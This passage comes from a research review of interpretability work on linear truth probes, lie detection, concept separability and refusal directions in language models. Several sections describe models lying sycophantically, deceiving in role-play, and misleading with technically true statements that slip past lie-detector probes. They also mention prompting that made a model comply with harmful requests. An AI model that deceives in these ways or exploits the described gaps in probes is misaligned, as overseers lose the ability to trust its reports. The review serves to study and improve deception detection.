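- empirical, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical, such as statements about what follows from what
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, where the model calls a described action wrong or not wrong

Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements. There were about 1,200 of each kind, except for the ethical statements, which were 4,000 examples from an existing dataset. The false versions differed from the true ones in several ways, such as a changed quantity, a changed name or an added "not", so that probes could not rely on any single type of change. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B.

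Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own kind, and a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Popular belief about the world can't easily explain this, because nobody believes that Frodo existed. A property such as "what an informed person would agree to" could still explain it.

The probes failed on two kinds of lying. To test sycophantic lying, the researchers first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics without any context. They then asked again after a user claiming to be an expert had named an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's, which happened in 8.5% of cases. For comparison, they repeated the same question with the same user naming the model's original answer. The model agreed with the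 user in both cases but contradicted its earlier answer only in the first. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 at distinguishing the two cases, barely better than guessing.

These replies may not be lies. If a professor of physics says the answer is D, a model might reasonably change its estimate and report the new one, which would be honest by the usual definition. A truth probe that scored both replies as honest would then be right. The researchers tried to reduce this risk by keeping only cases where the model had been confident in its original answer, or only those where that answer was correct, and the results hardly changed. But an expert can still change a confident model's estimate. A probe trained on the sycophantic cases did separate the two kinds of reply, so the activations contain information about whether the user's answer conflicts with the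 original one, but this doesn't show that the model still favours the original answer.

In the other failed case, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers supplied true and false statements as its replies. They counted the true statements as lies, because a user who had asked for falsehoods would not expect them. This reverses the usual labels, so a probe that tracked only literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked what the user expected would be near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they seem to have tracked neither consistently, perhaps because the instruction to pretend changes how the model represents the statement.

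Post-training may have widened the gap between sycophancy and other falsehoods. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth (all but the ethical) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the same procedure gave 0.62 and 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, though the two changes occurring together does not show that one causes the other. The effect also depends on the method, since in Qwen models it appeared only when the researchers constrained the probe's weights much more strongly.

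### General directions and narrow ones

A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each one, including both kinds of lying. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes missed it. They argue that earlier researchers inferred too quickly from poor transfer that no such direction existed.

It is less clear what such a direction represents, because a probe can work on several kinds of dishonesty even if the model has no general representation of truth. Suppose a model stores factual truth and sycophancy separately, along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Honest and dishonest cases have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for facts, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) for sycophancy. A probe trained on only one of them does no better than chance on the other. A probe trained on both finds (0.71, 0.71), which is the sum of the two directions scaled to unit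 length, and it classifies all four cases correctly. A probe can therefore do well on every dataset in its training mix whether or not the model has a general representation of truth, and those results don't show how it would do on a kind of lying that was left out.

The researchers then looked for directions at different points on the spectrum. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until they had five general directions at right angles to each other. The first was between 85% and 100% accurate on every dataset, and the later ones also worked across all of them. Next they removed directions common to smaller groups of datasets. Finally, they trained probes on one dataset at a time. Most of these directions were accurate on their own dataset and close to chance on the others.

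So narrow directions exist, but an ordinary probe would be unlikely to find them because it also uses shared information. The procedure removes this shared information before looking for directions that do not transfer, which partly guarantees that it will find them. However, plenty of information about truth remains after the removal, which the procedure does not guarantee.

A different test shows directions that are shared by some kinds of truth but not all. The researchers erased everything that a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth, then trained new probes on the other kinds. These probes still classified their own data perfectly, so none needed the erased information. But they now transferred to some kinds of truth and failed completely on others, depending on what had been erased and what the probe had been trained on. When the researchers fitted a model of overlapping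 sets of directions to these results, directions common to three to six datasets had the largest share, and those common to all datasets or specific to one had less.

### Instructions, difficulty and unfamiliar facts

Even for one kind of truth, the direction can change with the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, probes trained on the two versions were almost at right angles, and at some layers a probe trained on bare statements did much worse on statements that followed the question. Probes trained with different wordings of the question closely resembled each other. The model may therefore process a statement differently when asked to judge it.

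The drop in performance is better evidence for this than the angle between probes. In Ying and colleagues' data, most pairs of truth probes had a cosine similarity near zero, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. A version of cosine similarity that gives less weight to directions in which activations hardly vary predicted transfer far better.

The difficulty of judging a statement limits truth directions more severely. Poulis and colleagues varied this difficulty while keeping the subject, the locations of cities, the same. A probe trained on simple statements transferred well to statements that joined two facts with "and", but failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these harder statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contained some information about whether these statements were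 true, but along a different direction. Performance began to break down with lists of three cities.

Arithmetic showed a similar decline. Probes could classify statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" as correct or incorrect, but only in later layers than for facts. Probes trained on sums with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on sums with three. With an instruction to check the answer, a probe trained on single operations separated true from false statements about cities perfectly, so some common direction exists for easy cases of both. The simplest explanation for the decline on harder cases is that the model hasn't computed the answer by the end of the statement, so there is no estimate for a probe to detect. The study did not check the models' own answers, so it cannot distinguish this from an estimate stored in some other form. It also used models of at most 9 billion parameters, and longer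 statements were always harder.

Vicidomini argues that truth also takes up more dimensions when the model doesn't know the facts. The study used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and found the main direction along which Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations differed between the two sentences in each pair. It then compared that direction with an ordinary linear probe.

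| Statements | AUROC of the main direction | AUROC of the trained probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of facts the model knows | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from a set where it knows about a third | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from a mixture with TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Both methods did worse on less familiar facts, as one would expect if they read the model's estimate of the truth rather than the truth itself. But the gap between them hardly grew from the first row to the second, so these figures give little support to the claim about dimensions. Mixing different kinds of statement had a much larger effect. The gap shows that the direction of greatest difference is not always the best one for classifying, perhaps because a trained probe can discount noise. It does not measure the number of dimensions in any case, because a linear probe also reads a single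 direction.

### Truth cones

The studies so far count directions that a probe can read. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) instead counts directions that change a model's answers. It adapts Wollschläger and colleagues' search for refusal cones, which are regions where every direction has to control refusal. The model saw simple statements about cities, animals and chemical elements and could reply only "Yes" or "No". The search was for directions where adding one made the model say "Yes" to false statements and ablating it made the model say "No" to true ones, with little effect on its replies to unrelated instructions.

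The table gives the average percentage of correct answers that changed when the researchers ablated directions drawn at random from each cone.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
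| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The larger models apparently have five-dimensional cones, and the smaller ones do not. This resembles the result for refusal, and the same caution applies, because many directions can work through one mechanism. The search does not work for every concept; it found no meaningful cone for whether a film review is positive or negative.

These results also include the ablation test that the early work on truth lacked. Removing a single direction changed nearly every correct "Yes" to "No". But it is doubtful that the direction represents truth. A direction for "answer yes" would pass both of the search's tests, since adding it would produce "Yes" and removing it would produce "No" whether or not the statement was true. Asking whether each statement is false could distinguish the two, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be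 "No". Marks and Tegmark's directions are less open to this objection because they came from plain statements with no question to answer, whereas Yu and colleagues optimised theirs on the answers.

Yu and colleagues also compared the cones with the difference in means. In Gemma 2 9B, one basis vector of each cone had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference in means, and the others had similarities of around 0.000000001. They take this to mean that the difference in means captures only one facet of truth. But two random directions in a space with that many dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.01 to 0.02. A value ten million times smaller almost certainly comes from how the search constructed the vectors, so it is weak evidence about how the model stores truth.

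### Detecting lies and steering answers

For detecting lies, it does not matter whether a general probe relies on one representation of truth or combines several, as long as it covers the cases it is used on. Bürger and colleagues tested a detector based on their general direction on 26 role-played situations that gave the model a motive to lie but no instruction to do so, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. The detector was about 95% accurate on Llama 3 8B's replies, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe and 73% for contrast-consistent search. The test covered only 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, which one of the researchers had picked by hand from 208, so accuracy on all 208 could well be lower.

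On new topics in familiar formats, the same detector scored 94% and the ordinary probe 95%. On statements joined by "and" or "or", the detector fell to 75%. How a probe is built seems to matter less than how far the new cases differ from its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier linear probes on role-played characters who contradict the facts, and likewise identifies training data as the biggest difference between the probes. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the widest possible range of cases, and warn that new kinds of deception could still escape detection.

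Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. An estate agent asked about termites, for example, might truthfully reply that the house passed an inspection in 2015. A probe would be correct to classify that reply as true, but the buyer would still be misled.

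When Ying and colleagues steered a model on factual questions, most narrow directions improved its answers slightly, but the general one made them worse. The effects were largest where the model was already confident and right, and close to zero where it had preferred the wrong answer. The narrow directions worked mainly by making wrong answers less probable, without making right ones more probable. So they can strengthen knowledge the model already expresses, but there is no sign that they bring out knowledge it has but doesn't express.

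The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the model's preference for correct answers more than the general direction did. The researchers suggest that the general direction lowers this preference because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The two-dimensional example shows how this could happen. Adding (0.71, 0.71) to the activation for a factual statement moves it as far along the axis for sycophancy as along the axis for facts. A probe can still separate true factual statements from false ones, because their activations do not vary along the sycophancy axis, but later layers may respond to any change along it. Training on more kinds of lying can therefore make a direction better for detection but worse for steering.

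## What would show that two concepts are separable inside a model?

A direction that mixes two concepts can pass the usual tests for one of them. For example, the general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found classified factual statements accurately, but steering along it may also have changed sycophancy. Testing whether two concepts are separable in a model therefore requires examining both. Even if a concept can be read separately from the other, that doesn't establish that it can be changed separately.

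Some pairs of concepts cannot vary independently. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and gender qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. Switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian do not qualify, because a word cannot be changed to both French and Russian at once. Causal separability is a property of the concepts, so a model could still represent two causally separable concepts in such a way that changing one also changes the other.

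### Why one contrast is not enough

Suppose that concept A adds a vector u_A to an activation whenever it is present, and that concept B adds u_B. Among inputs with A, a share P(B | A) also have B, so their mean activation contains u_A + P(B | A) u_B. The mean for inputs without A contains only P(B | not A) u_B. If everything else averages out, the difference in means for A is

v = u_A + [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] u_B

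The difference in means between sentences with A and sentences without it equals u_A only if B is equally common in both sets. Suppose A is "in French" and B is "about a man", and 90% of the French sentences in a dataset are about men, compared with 20% of the English ones. If u_A = (1, 0) and u_B = (0, 1), the difference in means is (1, 0.7), and its cosine similarity to u_A is 1/√1.49, or 0.82.

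Adding this direction to the activation for an English sentence about a woman, (0, 0), gives (1, 0.7). The activation is now fully French, which would probably please a researcher, but it is also 70% of the way to being about a man. Ablating the direction from the activation for an English sentence about a man, (0, 1), leaves (−0.47, 0.67), which removes a third of the gender signal even though the sentence contained no French.

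Collecting more sentences with the same imbalance would not help. A trained probe might not do better either because, as Park and colleagues point out, it can learn to use a correlated concept. If each coordinate also has random noise with a variance of 1 and half the sentences are French, the best linear probe in this example points along (1, 0.62).

We can't tell from the two averages that a second concept is involved, because a model in which French adds (1, 0.7) and gender adds nothing would produce the same difference. The problem is worst when B is present exactly when A is, which makes the difference u_A + u_B. Contrasting harmful and harmless requests comes close to this, because a chat model usually refuses the harmful ones, so any signals for harm and refusal appear together.

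### Crossed datasets and identifiability

A crossed dataset has equal numbers of French sentences about men, French sentences about women, English sentences about men, and English sentences about women. Half of each language group is then about men, so the term in brackets is zero and the difference in means is exactly u_A. Matched pairs, such as a sentence and its translation, also make this term zero because B is constant within each pair.

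We can also use the four averages to test whether the effects of A and B are additive. If they are, the average for inputs with both concepts plus the average for inputs with neither equals the sum of the two averages for inputs with only one. If the two sums are far apart, the effect of A depends on B, so no single vector describes that effect.

Crossing the data removes only the confounds the researcher has thought of. Every other concept C adds [P(C | A) − P(C | not A)] u_C to the difference. For example, French sentences balanced for gender might still be more formal.

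In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes work when concepts are correlated. They generated about 380,000 sentences with labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how often particular values occurred together, such as positive sentiment and science. They then trained probes on the activations of two small models. The probes tracked their concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, and less well above that. In the French example, the correlation is 0.70 if half the sentences are French. No method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, though in theory a few examples in which they differ may be enough.

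Statisticians would call this a question of identifiability, meaning whether enough data of a given kind would determine the right answer. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that data without labels can be enough. Its method takes pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", and learns to represent the difference between each pair's activations with as few vectors as possible.

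Training a method to describe each difference with few vectors favours the correct vectors. For example, suppose two concepts have the effects (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the method has learned the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). When only the second concept changes, the difference is (0, 1). Describing it takes one of the correct vectors but both of the learned ones, because (0, 1) = (1, 1) − (1, 0). If the two concepts always changed together and by the same amount, every difference would be a multiple of (1, 1), and the method would merge them into one.

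The theorem requires that, for any two concepts, each changes in some pairs where the other stays the same. It also assumes that concepts have linear effects and that no effect is a combination of the others. Under these conditions, the method recovers the concepts' directions, but not their lengths, signs or order. Ordinary sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee, so one of their features may combine several concepts.

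### Angles and superposition

Once researchers have a direction for each concept, the easiest test is to measure the cosine similarity between them. A value near zero is weak evidence of separability, because random directions would usually give one too, and a high value doesn't rule separability out. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with vectors for "cat" and "happy" that are not orthogonal. A probe orthogonal to the "happy" vector can still detect "cat" perfectly, and a probe orthogonal to the "cat" vector can detect "happy".

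The same applies to the earlier model, where truth lies along (1, 0) and topic along (0.6, 0.8). The probe (0.8, −0.6) responds only to truth, and the probe (0, 1) responds only to topic.

For steering, it matters how the model itself reads the concepts. Suppose later layers measure B by taking the dot product of the activation with a vector w_B. Steering by α along A's direction v_A changes that measurement by

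α (w_B · v_A)

so B is unaffected if v_A is orthogonal to w_B. The usual comparison is between v_A and v_B, the directions that the two concepts add to the activation, and it leaves w_B out. If later layers read topic along (0, 1), adding the truth direction does not disturb it. If they read topic along (0.6, 0.8), each unit of truth adds 0.6 to topic. In the middle of a network, w_B is usually unknown, and different components may read the same concept in different ways.

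Superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, limits how separable concepts can be. Every concept can have its own probe, unaffected by the other concepts, only if no concept's vector is a combination of the rest, and a space of d dimensions can contain at most d such vectors. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes the common view that concepts greatly outnumber dimensions, in which case not every concept could have such a probe.

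For example, three concepts in two dimensions could lie at equal angles, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Reading along (1, 0) gives 1 when only the first concept is present and −0.5 when only the second is. A unit that ignores negative values would handle both cases correctly. But when both concepts are present, the reading is 0.5, so the first appears half as strong as it is. The arrangement therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together.

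In a larger space, the overlaps are smaller but there are more of them. If 100 other concepts with random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are active at strength 1, their combined interference along any given direction is typically about √(100/4096), or 0.16. Strong steering also magnifies the effect of a small overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.016, moving an activation 100 units along one moves it 1.6 units along the other. With superposition, separability is a matter of degree, so a useful test has to measure how much one concept changes when the other does.

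### The causal inner product

Cosine similarity depends on the choice of coordinates, so Park and colleagues looked for a measure of angle that would reflect meaning. They worked at the last layer, where the model scores each word in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the word's output vector γ with the activation. This is the only layer where researchers know which vector the model uses to read a concept from the activation. For gender, for example, that vector is the difference between the output vectors for "queen" and "king".

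They define a causal inner product as one that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal. To find one, they assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one such concept gives no information about the other. Learning that a word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the choice without settling it, and they pick the simplest remaining option:

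⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. The formula is equivalent to rescaling the space so that these vectors vary equally in all directions (whitening) and then taking an ordinary dot product.

In tests on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, most pairs were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as different verb endings or different pairs of languages. The researchers also used the formula to construct steering vectors. Adding the male-to-female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. In similar contexts, the vector raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but left that of "King" relative to "king" almost unchanged, so it changed gender with almost no effect on capitalisation.

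The steering result is better evidence of separability than the angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique, applies the same whitening to the output vectors of Gemma-2B and finds near-orthogonality almost everywhere. Words for joy were roughly orthogonal to words for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made up of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", also passed the orthogonality test, as did real categories when random vectors replaced the trained ones. If a space had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, whitening could make every pair of word vectors exactly orthogonal, whatever the words meant.

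We should therefore expect a near-zero value by default, so finding one is only weak evidence of separability. The large values that Park and colleagues found among verb endings and languages are more informative because they differ from that default.

A more basic obstacle for refusal and truthfulness is that the method defines a concept by pairs of single words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness does not correspond to any particular pairs. One pair can also stand for several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" can refer to monarchs or playing cards. Park and colleagues also did not extend the method to the middle layers, where most refusal and truthfulness directions are found.

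### Comparing probes

Ying and colleagues weight cosine similarity by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations in the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

Suppose activations have a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, but their similarity is 0.998 when each coordinate is weighted by its variance. They differ only in a coordinate that hardly varies, so they rank almost all inputs the same way. In Ying and colleagues' data, nearly all the variation in activations lay in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well truth probes transferred between datasets, and ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%.

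The weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its success at predicting transfer is less surprising. It also depends on the data used. In the French example, perfect probes for language and gender would have a weighted similarity of 0.70 because the French sentences in that dataset are more often about men. On a crossed dataset, the weighted similarity of the same probes would be zero.

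The weighted similarity is also a limited guide to steering. A coordinate that hardly varies has little effect on classification, but later layers may still respond when an intervention changes it. Adding (1, 3) and adding (1, −3) move the second coordinate in opposite directions, a difference the weighted similarity does not reflect.

Testing whether a probe for one concept can predict another has similar weaknesses. The probe may succeed because the concepts are correlated in the data, or fail because it missed something they share, as Ying and colleagues argue about kinds of truth. Even a clean failure shows only that a researcher can read the concepts separately, not that steering one would leave the other unchanged. Mueller and colleagues found that most of the sparse autoencoder features they examined tracked just one of four concepts, but steering the best feature for a concept often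 changed several concepts.

### Erasing one concept and reading the other

Another approach is to remove all linear information about A and check whether a newly trained probe can still read B. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method for the removal, short for least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess, by any of the standard (convex) measures of error, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Among the linear transformations, with or without a constant shift, that make the means equal, LEACE changes the activations least on average. For a concept with two values, its formula simplifies to

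h′ = h − [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) / (dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d)] d

where d is the difference in means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations.

The term in square brackets measures the concept along Σ⁻¹d, the probe direction from Marks and Tegmark's theorem. The formula then removes that amount along the difference in means. Directional ablation measures and removes the concept along the same direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are equivalent when the activations have zero mean and equal variance in every direction.

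Measuring a concept along one direction and subtracting it along another can prevent damage to other concepts. In the truth-and-topic model, ablating the truth direction also removed 36% of the topic signal. If truth and topic are independent in the data, LEACE measures truth along (0.8, −0.6) and subtracts exactly the truth component, which lies along (1, 0). An activation t × (1, 0) + s × (0.6, 0.8) becomes s × (0.6, 0.8), with the topic signal intact. The two concepts are therefore separable in this example, and the damage came from the method used to remove truth.

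The side effect returns when the data are confounded, as in the unbalanced French dataset. If half the sentences are French, LEACE subtracts (1, 0.7) × ½ from the French activations and adds the same amount to the English ones. The gender coordinate for sentences about men changes from 1 to 0.65 in French and to 1.35 in English. A later layer tuned to a value of 1 would therefore receive a different input. The erasure test would not detect this change, because a new probe could still tell men from women.

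LEACE also doesn't guarantee that all information about a concept is removed. Suppose activations are split equally between 2 and −2 when concept A is present, and are all 0 when it is absent. Both means are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a nonlinear layer could detect A from the distance to zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can remain informative by AUROC when the means are equal. For example, if nine of every ten activations in one class are at 1 and the tenth is at −9, their mean is 0, but they rank above a class at 0 in 90% of comparisons.

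Two classes can also have equal means across a whole dataset but different means within parts of it. If true affirmative and false negated statements lie at 1, and false affirmative and true negated statements lie at −1, the overall means for true and false statements are equal. A linear probe would still separate true from false perfectly among affirmative statements alone.

### Why orthogonal directions can still interact

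All these tests look at activations at one point in the network, but later layers can connect concepts that are separate at that point. Suppose an activation is (a, b), with A stored in the first coordinate and B in the second. The next layer leaves a alone and computes

b′ = b + ReLU(a)

where ReLU(a) is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. Starting from (2, 1), the layer gives (2, 3). If a researcher first ablates A, the activation becomes (0, 1) and the layer leaves it at (0, 1), so B has fallen from 3 to 1. Ablating B instead gives (2, 0), which the layer turns into (2, 2), and A is unchanged.

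The two directions are orthogonal, yet B depends on A, but not the reverse. A researcher who ablated only B and measured A would wrongly conclude that the concepts were independent. The effect also depends on the strength and sign of the intervention. Raising a from 2 to 3 raises B by 1, but lowering a from −1 to −2 has no effect on B.

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for this kind of interaction in real models. They used their optimisation method to find a refusal direction exactly orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. On 128 harmful instructions, they ablated one direction and measured the cosine similarity between the other and the last token's activation at each layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in the later layers. This effect must come from the layers in between, because removing a component along one direction leaves the projection onto an orthogonal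 one unchanged at the point of intervention.

This led them to define representational independence. Two directions r and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every one of them,

cos(h, r) = cos(h with v ablated, r) and cos(h, v) = cos(h with r ablated, v)

where the ablation applies at each layer in turn, so that any indirect effects have time to appear. The equality has to hold both ways, which would catch the one-sided dependence in the ReLU example. The researchers then added a penalty for violations to their search. In Gemma 2 2B it produced a refusal direction that hardly affected the difference-in-means direction and was hardly affected by it. The further independent directions that they found had less influence on refusal.

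Requiring exactly equal cosine similarities is awkward because cosine similarity also depends on the activation's length. Ablating the first coordinate of (3, 4) leaves its projection onto the second axis at 4 but raises its cosine similarity with that axis from 0.8 to 1. In a large space, one direction usually accounts for little of an activation's length, so this effect should be small. The measurements also cover only the last token of harmful instructions.

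A more important limitation is that the definition concerns directions, not behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions all control refusal, so two directions can be independent in this sense and still affect the same behaviour. Finding that a refusal direction and a truthfulness direction are representationally independent would therefore not show that ablating one leaves the other behaviour unchanged. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues' features had almost no interaction effects when steered together, but steering one of them still often changed several concepts.

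### Changing one concept and measuring the other

The most direct test is to change one concept and check that only the model's behaviour for that concept changes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this, built from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city, for example, has a country, a language, a continent, a time zone, a latitude and a longitude.

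To test a candidate feature for "continent", the researchers run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the feature's value. They then run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the feature's value with the one from the Tokyo sentence. If the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the feature carries information about the continent. They make the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". This operation, called an interchange intervention, copies a value from a real input, which avoids setting the feature to a value that no input would produce.

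Two scores summarise the results for an attribute A:

Cause = share of questions about A where the answer changes to the other entity's value

Iso = share of questions about the other attributes where the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes

The overall score is the average of the two. Replacing the model's entire representation of Paris with that of Tokyo would ideally give a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0, while doing nothing gives 0 and 1. Both have an overall score of 0.5, so the two components need to be checked separately. Iso is also an average across attributes, so it can hide a serious side effect. A feature for "continent" that always changed the language but none of the other four attributes would have an Iso of 0.8.

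A perfect score may be impossible for some pairs of attributes. A city's country determines its continent, so a model told that Paris is in Japan might reasonably place it in Asia. Huang and colleagues accept that a model may not represent two attributes separately, and they treat evidence of this as a finding about the model. But a score can also be low because the method selected a poor feature. Of the methods they compared on Llama 2 7B, they got the best results from one they trained to change the target attribute while preserving the others.

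An equivalent test for two behaviours such as refusal and truthfulness would need four measurements, covering the effect of each of the two interventions on both behaviours. It would also need more than one steering strength, because a side effect may be invisible at low strength, and an intervention too weak to change its target would look perfectly selective.

The outcome also depends on which vector the researcher uses. Adding a short orthogonal vector hardly changed the traits that Venkatesh and Kurapath measured, but the model's outputs as a whole were much less stable. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards truthfulness moved its scores for the next token a distance of 206, and adding an orthogonal vector as long as the steering vector moved them a further 121. In Qwen2.5-3B the two distances were 113 and 118.

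The researchers emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores even further, by 227 in Llama and 166 in Qwen. But replacing the vector removes its original effect as well as adding a new one. If the two effects are unrelated, their combined distance should be about √(206² + 121²) = 239 in Llama and √(113² + 118²) = 164 in Qwen, close to the observed values. So the orthogonal vectors were probably about as disruptive as any other vector of the same length.

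Vectors that have the same effect on a target trait can differ in what else they change. A selective intervention test covers only one vector at one place in the network. If that vector changes the target trait but not a second behaviour, the two are separable there, at least on the prompts tested. If it changes both, another vector might still separate them, so researchers would have to search for one before concluding that the two are inseparable in the model.

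## Is refusal separable from the judgement that a request is harmful?

Harmfulness is the concept researchers are most likely to confuse with refusal. Because the refusal direction comes from comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones, it could represent a judgement that the request is harmful, a decision to decline it, or some of each. Arditi and colleagues left open which. The judgement and the decision don't always agree. A model might decline a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, or answer a request that its activations represent as harmful.

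### Four kinds of request

Suppose harmfulness adds a vector u_H to an activation and refusal adds u_R. Leaving out everything else, the four kinds of request then have these activations:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | u_H + u_R | u_H |
| Harmless | u_R | 0 |

The usual contrast subtracts answered harmless requests from refused harmful ones, which gives u_H + u_R, the sum of the harmfulness and refusal components. Two other contrasts separate the components. Subtracting answered harmless requests from answered harmful ones leaves u_H, and subtracting answered harmless requests from refused harmless ones leaves u_R.

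These two kinds of request are rarer and less typical. The harmful ones a model answers may be mild or ambiguous, and the harmless ones it refuses tend to sound dangerous. A model may also answer a harmful request because it failed to detect the harm. The model's activation would then lack u_H, even though a person had labelled the request harmful.

### Early evidence

*Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou and colleagues, tested whether a model still represents a request as harmful when it complies. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction in Vicuna-13B from 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions, and it classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy. They then changed the prompts so that Vicuna complied with the vast majority of harmful requests. The direction's accuracy stayed above 90%, so they concluded that the model had not simply misclassified the requests as safe.

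The harmful instructions came from AdvBench, a list of short commands, and the benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. A direction that tracked the difference in style between the two sources would also have stayed accurate when the refusals stopped.

In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) controlled for style by generating 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that share a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. The two sets have almost the same average length. The researchers varied refusal by adding a safety prompt, a short text before the question that tells the model to behave safely. This let them compare the same question when the model is more and less likely to refuse it.

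The table shows the effect of Llama 2's official safety prompt on five of the eight models they tested.

| Model | Harmful questions answered (%), without and with the safety prompt | Harmless questions refused (%), without and with the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0 → 0 | 4 → 21 |
| Code Llama Instruct | 4 → 1 | 6 → 20 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21 → 5 | 1 → 8 |
| Orca 2 | 54 → 2 | 0 → 4 |
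| OpenChat 3.5 | 67 → 12 | 0 → 2 |

The researchers took each model's last-layer activations at the end of the prompt and reduced them to the few directions along which they varied most. They fitted one boundary between harmful and harmless questions, and another between questions the model tended to refuse and those it tended to answer. Harmful and harmless questions were already easy to tell apart without a safety prompt. Adding one moved both kinds of question in similar directions, towards more refusal, without noticeably increasing the separation between them.

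Orca 2 could therefore distinguish the harmful questions even while answering more than half of them. The safety prompt changed how the model responded to them. But Zheng and colleagues did not alter the activations directly at this stage, so the result does not show whether the model's refusals depend on its representation of harmfulness.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the two concepts at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template. The model has read the full instruction at both positions, but the researchers had evidence that refusal often forms only at the template tokens.

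The researchers gave only straightforward requests to chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. At each position, they formed one cluster of activations from harmful requests the model refused and another from harmless requests it answered. They then took harmful requests the model answered and harmless requests it refused, and checked which cluster each kind was closer to.

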